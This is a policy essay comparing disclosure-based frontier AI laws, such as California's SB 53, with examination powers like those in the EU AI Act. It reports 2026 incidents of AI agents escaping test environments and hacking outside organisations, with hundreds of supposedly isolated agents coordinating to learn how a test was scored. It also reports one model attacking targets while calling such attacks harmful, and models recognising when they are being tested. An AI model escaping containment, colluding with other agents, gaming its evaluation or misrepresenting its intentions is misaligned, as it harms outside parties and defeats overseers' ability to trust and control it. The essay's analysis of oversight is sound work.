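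Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act's disclosure rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. A company with revenue of $500 million a year takes in more than $1 million a day. Suppose keeping a promise in its framework would delay a release by a week and cost $20 million. The company would save $19 million by breaking the promise, even if the Attorney General were certain to discover the breach and win the maximum penalty. The law therefore depends heavily on companies' fear of embarrassment and of other lawsuits. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, considered the penalties weak even compared with those in the EU's AI Act.

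### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. It at first differed substantially from California's law, but an amendment signed in March 2026 closely aligned the two, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. New York still requires companies to report incidents sooner, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It also allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The department already examines banks and insurers, so its staff should at least be used to questioning firms that know more than they do.

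Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315, a law that KPMG (2026) describes as based on those of California and New York, with additional requirements. The most important addition is that frontier developers must hire independent auditors.

California nearly required audits too. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made developers undergo an annual third-party audit of their compliance with their own safety protocols. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, this requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final Act only requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties and to state how far outside evaluators were involved with each model, and developers may lawfully report no involvement.

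An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework mainly needs access to its records and staff. Judging whether the framework is good enough takes more expertise, and there is no agreed standard for doing so. A company whose framework requires very little could therefore pass the first kind of audit just by following it.

Even so, a single state's audits could protect people elsewhere. Brookings, a think tank, argues that companies are unlikely to vary their safety practices by state, so SB 53 in effect sets a national standard. The same reasoning applies to Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus on laws that make developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. All three enacted laws also let developers meet some of their state duties by following substantially equivalent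 federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

### "Trust but verify"

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to help California develop a better approach. In response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) set out eight principles based on "trust but verify", a phrase best known from President Reagan's arms control talks with the Soviet Union.

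Bommasani and colleagues found that AI companies had no settled norms for transparency and disclosed too little about important matters, including how they acquired data, kept their models safe and tested them before release. They recommended requiring companies to publish more, under clear standards set by policymakers. They also wanted independent checks on companies' safety claims, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after release. Their case studies of consumer products and the energy industry supported drawing on companies' expertise while also verifying their claims.

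In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting this into practice. It explains that SB 53 relies on AI companies, because they hold much of the technical expertise, to design and carry out their own ways of managing risk and to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their practices work.

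SB 53 fits the first half of that description much better than the second. The missile treaty Reagan signed with the Soviet Union in 1987 let each side send inspectors to the other's missile sites. SB 53 gives no official the power to enter an AI company, test a model or see raw results.

| What needs checking | What SB 53 provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company follows its own framework | Whistleblowers, and lawsuits by the Attorney General | Anyone whose regular job is to look for breaches |
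| Whether the framework is strict enough | Publication, so that outsiders can criticise it | A minimum standard |
| Whether the company's tests were sound | Summaries of the assessments and their results | Full results, and somebody to repeat the tests |
| Whether the company has reported every serious incident | Reports from employees and the public | A right to inspect the company's logs |

Under SB 53, evidence that the company did not select comes mainly from employees and members of the public who choose to come forward. They can expose a lying company, but they are less likely to notice that an honest company has tested for the wrong thing. The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that sincerely believes the results of a bad test has probably not broken that rule.

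California has begun to build some of what is missing. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January. It creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called these organisations "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. A separate law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors. SB 813 resembles Hadfield and Clark's plan for licensed private regulators, except that no company has to use one. The companies with the most to hide can decline to be assessed, and the scheme will put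 pressure on them only if customers or officials treat that as a bad sign.

According to the Carnegie guide, California also has to strengthen the network of people who can evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Some choices about SB 53 are still open, such as how detailed a framework should be and which incident reports officials should deal with first. The state and the companies it oversees are recruiting from the same small group of experts. One of the guide's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California report, now works at Anthropic.

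### Eleven months of disclosure

The major AI developers now publish safety frameworks, but this is weak evidence that SB 53 works, because they already did so voluntarily before it passed. The California Legislature acknowledged this in the Act, though it also found that some companies' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. SB 53 made the promises in these frameworks binding.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how outsiders can use published frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that the company's framework required for a model so capable of hacking. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if such a model could also work on its own for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Without a published framework, the Midas Project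 would have had nothing to compare the release with. But deciding who was right meant judging how long the model could work unsupervised, and OpenAI had run the tests of that ability.

Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents companies have reported. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first figures, as anonymous totals, after 1 January 2027. A low total could mean that little went wrong, that the definition of an incident excluded most of what went wrong, or that companies failed to report incidents.

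In the most prominent court case so far, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after its agents hacked into outside computer systems over the summer. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a centuries-old legal claim that does not depend on any disclosure law.

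Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. The state still has to prove its case, but if the accusation is true, officials who needed to know what had happened inside an AI company could not simply inspect the company themselves.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it, with one point for each yes. The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies, and their average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

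That drop exaggerates the change, because the researchers had added new questions and new companies. If ten companies average 50 and three newcomers average 10, the overall average falls to about 41 even though no company has disclosed less. But some returning companies did score lower. The edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it is useful mainly as a baseline for measuring the law's effect. The index counts what companies disclose, so a company with a dangerous model could still earn a high score.

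### Knowing what matters and whether it is true

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues anticipated the main weakness of SB 53 in an essay written before the law, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They asked whether companies can comply with any proposed AI rule, and whether compliance would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. They argued that disclosure works only if agencies have the technical expertise and capacity to identify the relevant information and verify it.

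An example from Guha and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell what information is relevant. In a 2023 study at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. But Guha and colleagues found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers, which an official who read only the chatbots' answers could not have known.

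AI models are far more capable now, so the same comparison might give a different result. Someone still has to make it, because SB 53 excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form. To decide whether a company has understated a biological risk, an official needs to know what is already public and what an attacker would still lack, which takes a biologist as well as an AI specialist.

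Guha and colleagues still favoured disclosure rules that would give the government information about new risks, such as systems for reporting harmful events, and six of them later worked on the California report. They also warned against rules that are impossible to meet. For example, a law might require every AI system to explain its decisions, but existing methods struggle to produce such explanations for the most advanced models.

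Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, identify three fallacies in laws that make developers describe their training data. In the first, which they call the specification gap, a law requires information that does not serve its purpose. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book. California's AB 2013 makes developers state whether their data include copyrighted material. Nearly every company that trains on text from the internet could truthfully say yes, and she still would not know whether her book was included. She needs a way to ask about her book specifically.

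The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues point to the difficulty of enforcing American nutrition labels, and AI disclosures are even harder to enforce. A laboratory can measure the salt in a tin of soup, but testing a finished model does not reveal everything that went into it, because the model can memorise a text without ever repeating it. Omissions are the hardest to catch. If a company used 41 data sources but lists only 40, an outsider with access to the listed data may be able to confirm that the company used it, but does not know what else to test for.

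The impact gap is the possibility that even accurate and relevant information changes nothing. The public may not understand what a company discloses, and the company may carry on as before.

These arguments concern training data, but SB 53 has similar weaknesses. It requires summaries of risk assessments, whereas a specialist would need to know the test conditions, the number of attempts and the failures. No agency routinely checks the summaries. A summary does little to protect a person at risk from an AI-assisted attack unless the Attorney General or the legislature acts on it. According to Stanford Law School's analysis, SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions" instead of verified compliance.

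### The case for starting with disclosure

Supporters of these laws reply that detailed rules would soon be out of date. A statute that listed the required safety tests in 2024, for instance, might well have left out tests for AI agents that cooperate to break into computers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The Carnegie guide describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in bad policies if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

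Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 is hard to update. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to key definitions, and the legislature then has to pass them. The group wants a federal law to let agencies set standards and hold companies to them. SB 53 is therefore harder to change in the matters the state decides than in those it leaves to companies, which can revise their frameworks whenever they like.

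Disclosure is also cheap, because a company can report on a new model within the technical document that most developers already publish at release. A start-up that has not trained a model above the computing threshold has no duties under SB 53, and one with revenue below $500 million escapes the most demanding ones. This makes it hard to accept the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's warning, reported by Fortune, that the Act could squeeze out start-ups. However, SB 53 costs so little partly because nobody has to pay for verification.

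The strongest argument for SB 53 is that it lets the state hold companies to what they publish. Before 2026 a developer could quietly ignore its own safety framework. The law now makes that a violation, along with misleading statements about whether the company has followed its framework. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can easily break a promise like "We will test every model for biological risks with two outside teams before release", but it is almost impossible to break one like "we will consider appropriate external input". A reader who applies Milgrom's extreme scepticism would assume that the vaguer company plans to do very little. If customers and officials do not read frameworks that way, the state needs to set a minimum standard for frameworks.

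Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". California has been quick to revise its approach, but the hacking incidents that prompted the revision were widely reported, so the state hardly needed confidential filings to learn of them. On 18 November it published recommendations that go well beyond disclosure. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom accused the federal government of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation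 to AI companies. A critic could say something similar about SB 53, which lets each company write its own framework.

Newsom leaves office in January. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms* (2026), he said on 1 December that he would soon sign an executive order to prepare state agencies, and that the legislation would more likely come in a special session called by his successor, Xavier Becerra. If the legislation passes, California will have to find people who can write the baseline standards and judge whether testers are competent.

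## AI oversight that rests on examination

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, order a company to give it access to a general-purpose AI model for testing. No official in California has this power. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary.

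### What the Commission can demand

The mildest power is to request documents. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can ask a developer for the records the Act already requires developers to keep, and for anything else needed to check whether the developer complies. The developer may let its lawyers answer, but it remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the office cannot tell from the documents whether the developer complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk to the EU, especially after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In an ordinary compliance check, disclosure therefore comes first, and someone has to read the documents well enough to notice that they are insufficient.

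The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets detailed rules for these evaluations. The rules came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They let the Commission ask for access to everything a company's own employees can reach, including source code, model weights and the computers that run the model. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can make the company switch off any logging that would record what the examiners do. Otherwise, the company could see the examiners' questions and train its next model to answer them well.

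The Commission may appoint outside experts and will probably need them, because the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contract with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that build them.

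The Act lets the Commission act on what it learns, and each power requires a different kind of judgement.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What its staff have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | To check compliance | Which documents matter, and what is missing |
| Evaluate a model | If the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | Which tests to run, and what the results mean |
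| Require safeguards | If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Whether the safeguards would work |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary and appropriate | Whether the danger outweighs the loss to users |
| Order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market | If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | Whether the danger is real, before a full investigation |
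| Impose a fine | If a breach was intentional or negligent, or a company refused access | Whether the evidence would survive a court's review |

A company can also offer to fix the problem, and under *Article 93* the European Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. An official who cannot tell whether a complicated promise would work is in much the same position as the official with limited understanding in Hakenes and Schnabel's model, who must either accept an argument or admit to not following it.

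Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A company with turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion, compared with the $1 million per violation that California can seek. Before fining a company, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

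### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews, 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

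In early December, the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open before the end of the month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So far, the first big test of Europe's examination powers depends on what the two companies have chosen to include in those replies.

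It is also unclear whether those powers cover this kind of incident. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models at the time. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes the Commission's position that duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, points out that the Act is a product law centred on when a product goes on the market, and sees no consensus on how it applies before then.

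The Commission's reading fits the danger better, since these models did harm before anyone could buy them. But some of its strongest remedies fit badly, because a model that was never on the market can't be withdrawn from it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggests checking whether companies have kept their promises under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident.

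The case for examination rests on missing reports as well as bad or incomplete answers, because an agency that waits for reports cannot ask about an incident it has never heard of. Soares says that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier incident, in May, in which its models got out of a test and reached RubyGems, a public library of software.

### Three proposals in Congress

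American lawmakers are considering similar powers. As of 4 December 2026, there were three major proposals for federal regulation of frontier AI, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

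| Proposal | What it adds | What the regulator would have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations and a power to block models, without binding federal safety standards | Whether the evidence about one particular model justifies blocking it |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model is released | Whether the evidence for a model is good enough to let it out |
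| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | How a company trains, tests and uses its models in-house, and how to measure the growth of their capabilities |

The FRONTIER Act was originally closer to a disclosure law. The bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, with Trahan as a cosponsor, would have required model descriptions, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It was drawn from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The revised version would need a more expert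 regulator, whose job would be harder in one respect because the bill lacks binding standards. Instead of checking whether a model meets a standard, officials would have to decide case by case how much danger is too much.

The MONITOR Act would reverse the default for AI models the regulator has not examined, keeping them off the market until it approves them. Suppose developers have 20 models ready and the agency has managed to examine only 12. Under the Act, the other eight would wait. If the agency instead had to find a reason to block a model, those eight would go on sale unexamined. The approval rule protects the public from models the agency does not yet understand, but it also makes everyone wait for them.

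The SAFE AI draft would require the broadest understanding from regulators. Evaluators working inside a company would see the finished model and its test results, but also who overruled whom and what the company did with a model before release. They would need enough interactional expertise to follow the engineers' discussions, and safeguards against adopting the engineers' views. The draft's limits on capability growth pose a separate problem, because enforcing them would require a reliable measure of capability. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

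Congress has been slow with much milder bills. Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Six days at OpenAI

Two investigations in 2026 give some idea of what examination adds to disclosure. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They were not paid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

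The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored, which suggests to a regulator what to fix. A company that assumed they were after the answers might just guard the answers better and leave the reason for the attack unaddressed.

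About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined were fake. Even if OpenAI had disclosed every transcript to a regulator in good faith, some would have misled a regulator who took them at face value. Only someone who compared the transcripts with other evidence could have identified the fake ones.

OpenAI set important limits on the investigation. It defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, according to the Redwood investigator's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The report itself looked back to 26 June but also stopped at 13 July, according to Redwood Research's copy. OpenAI has since described another incident on 19 July, in which agents reached its own research computers (statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, 2026). OpenAI also redacted the report, although the investigators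 say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they point out.

Six days were not enough to establish why the agents became willing to do this. METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged such behaviour, and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

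A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing such restrictive terms. The reader proposed giving investigators access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and passing a law requiring that access after serious incidents. The criticism has some force, but the false transcripts show how much three competent people can add in less than a week, and the restricted inquiry was still much better than none.

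### The UK institute examines its own test

The UK AI Security Institute had a different kind of access because it ran the test itself. In July it gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and later found that some had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It disclosed this in early August (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

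The institute had run the challenge 122 times, and unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of those runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. If the institute had examined only ten of the runs, chosen at random, it would have had about a 40 per cent chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions.

Lagonsin (2026) explains in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the institute had also made the conditions deliberately permissive, with internet access on and filters against cyber misuse off. Such conditions help show what a model might do without its safeguards, but not how often a customer's version would do it. They also made the test dangerous to outsiders. The institute says no harm resulted, though it was judging the consequences of its own mistake.

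Because the institute controlled the test, it could rerun the scenario and change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with a company's written account. It described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which suggests that the model was not attacking because it thought the target was part of the exercise. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful, so an overseer who relied on its answers would have expected better behaviour.

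The replays are good evidence against a simple misunderstanding, but they do not show what in the model's training produced the behaviour. Only Anthropic has the full training records. Anthropic published its own assessment in October and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

A developer can also review far more material than an outsider. After four incidents of its own, Anthropic scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No outside team could read that many transcripts in six days, or even in six years. But because Claude was reviewing the work of Claude models, an outsider would want to test whether it catches planted incidents.

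### What tests leave open

A test can reveal a dangerous ability but, as Rost notes, cannot rule one out, partly because somebody else may try harder. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in every 100 attempts. An examiner who makes 50 attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 500 has a 99 per cent chance of at least one. The attacker may also have better tools or think of a method that the examiner did not.

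Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Tests also wear out. SuperGLUE, a set of language problems meant to be hard for AI, lasted about 18 months before models beat the human score. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe what this does to a score with a simple equation:

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

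Here *s* is the model's score, *q* is its true ability, and *ξ* is a consistent bias, which may arise because the model saw the questions during training. The random error is *ε*, and *B* measures how well the questions distinguish between leading models. A question does this best when its difficulty is close to what those models can manage. A question they all get right, or all get wrong, doesn't distinguish between them. So *B* falls as models improve, and the random error in the score grows.

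Regulators should care about *B* because when it falls, a model that should be blocked is more likely to pass. Suppose a law blocks any model that scores 50 or more on a test of dangerous ability. A model's true level is 55, and the test has no bias but has a random error with a standard deviation of 3. The model will score below 50 about 5 per cent of the time. If *B* halves while the law and the model stay the same, the standard deviation doubles to 6, and the model will score below 50 about 20 per cent of the time.

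Harder questions would restore *B*, but only leading experts can write them, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises ever faster as models improve. They also argue that private test-makers invest too little, because most of the benefit of a good test goes to other people. They recommend protected collections of questions that experts keep renewing, with public procedures for how the tests are made and run. This is again tiered disclosure, applied to the examiner instead of the firm, since outsiders can judge a test by its published procedures but publishing the questions would ruin it.

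Some of these limits are legal or financial. An examiner with a legal right of access does not have to accept the company's dates, and a larger team can make more attempts. But a failed attempt does not prove that a danger is absent, however much access or money the examiner has. An agency that has to approve models before release would face that difficulty with every model.

### Before release or after?

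The best argument for examining a model before release is that some releases cannot be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot make everyone who has downloaded them delete their copies. Requiring approval also gives a company a strong reason to answer questions quickly and clearly, because delay postpones the release. After release, the company can keep earning money from the model while it takes its time answering.

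Delays also keep useful models from doctors, researchers and people who defend computer networks, though, and a backlog could make those delays longer. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and each takes a team of examiners 30 days. One team would need 600 days to review them all, so it would fall 235 days further behind every year. Two teams could keep up, if the agency could hire them and developers did not submit many updates as well. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) doubts that government agencies can hire enough people who understand these systems. Lorica is wary of new regulation and rates the risk of an AI catastrophe as low, but still calls short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise. A regulator could reserve long reviews for models that are much more capable than anything already on sale, but it would first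 have to identify them.

An approval power is also easy to abuse. All three American proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, and Gadinis points out that the president can dismiss its head. An official who wanted to favour one company or punish another could delay an application without ever refusing it. The usual reply is that the White House can already put pressure on developers, as it did on Anthropic in June, and that a statute could at least require deadlines, written reasons and court review. Those rules would help against an open refusal, but less against an official who keeps asking questions. Frances Kelsey did the same with thalidomide for good reasons, so a reviewer would have to understand the questions to tell legitimate scrutiny from abuse.

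Giving examiners copies of a frontier model's weights also creates a security risk, because the weights are worth stealing and every agency or contractor that holds a copy is another place to steal them from. The EU's rules require outside experts to maintain proper security and let the Commission dismiss those who do not. It is safer to leave the weights where they are and send the examiners to them, as METR's team went to OpenAI. But the company then controls the building and the computers, and might watch the tests. The Commission's power to have logging switched off is meant to address this, although the examiners would need enough technical skill to check that it is off.

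Approval may also make people trust a model more than the tests justify. Lorica gives the example of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to many bad mortgage investments before 2008. Public examiners would not have that conflict of interest, but they could still be wrong, and a government's approval probably reassures people more than a rating does. American securities law bans claims of official endorsement, but an AI law could not simply do the same, because approving a model means judging it. It could require examiners to state in the approval which version they tested, for which dangers and for how long, and it could make clear that approval is no defence if the model later does harm.

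A reasonable system would require approval before release for models that could cause irreversible harm, and would continue examination after release. Opponents of approval sometimes conclude that examination should wait until after release, when real use provides better evidence. They are right about common, minor faults, but with a rare disaster, that evidence would come only after the harm had occurred.

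The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute are a problem for both sides because they all happened during testing, so an approval decision on release day would have come too late. Oversight may need to begin when a company first gives a powerful model access to tools, networks or its own research. Lorica thinks that requiring an evaluation before a company uses a model to develop its successor is practical, at least in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and doubts that the company's own assessment would be enough. Anthropic has voluntarily begun giving METR researchers access similar to that of its employees, which would let them see a model at that stage.
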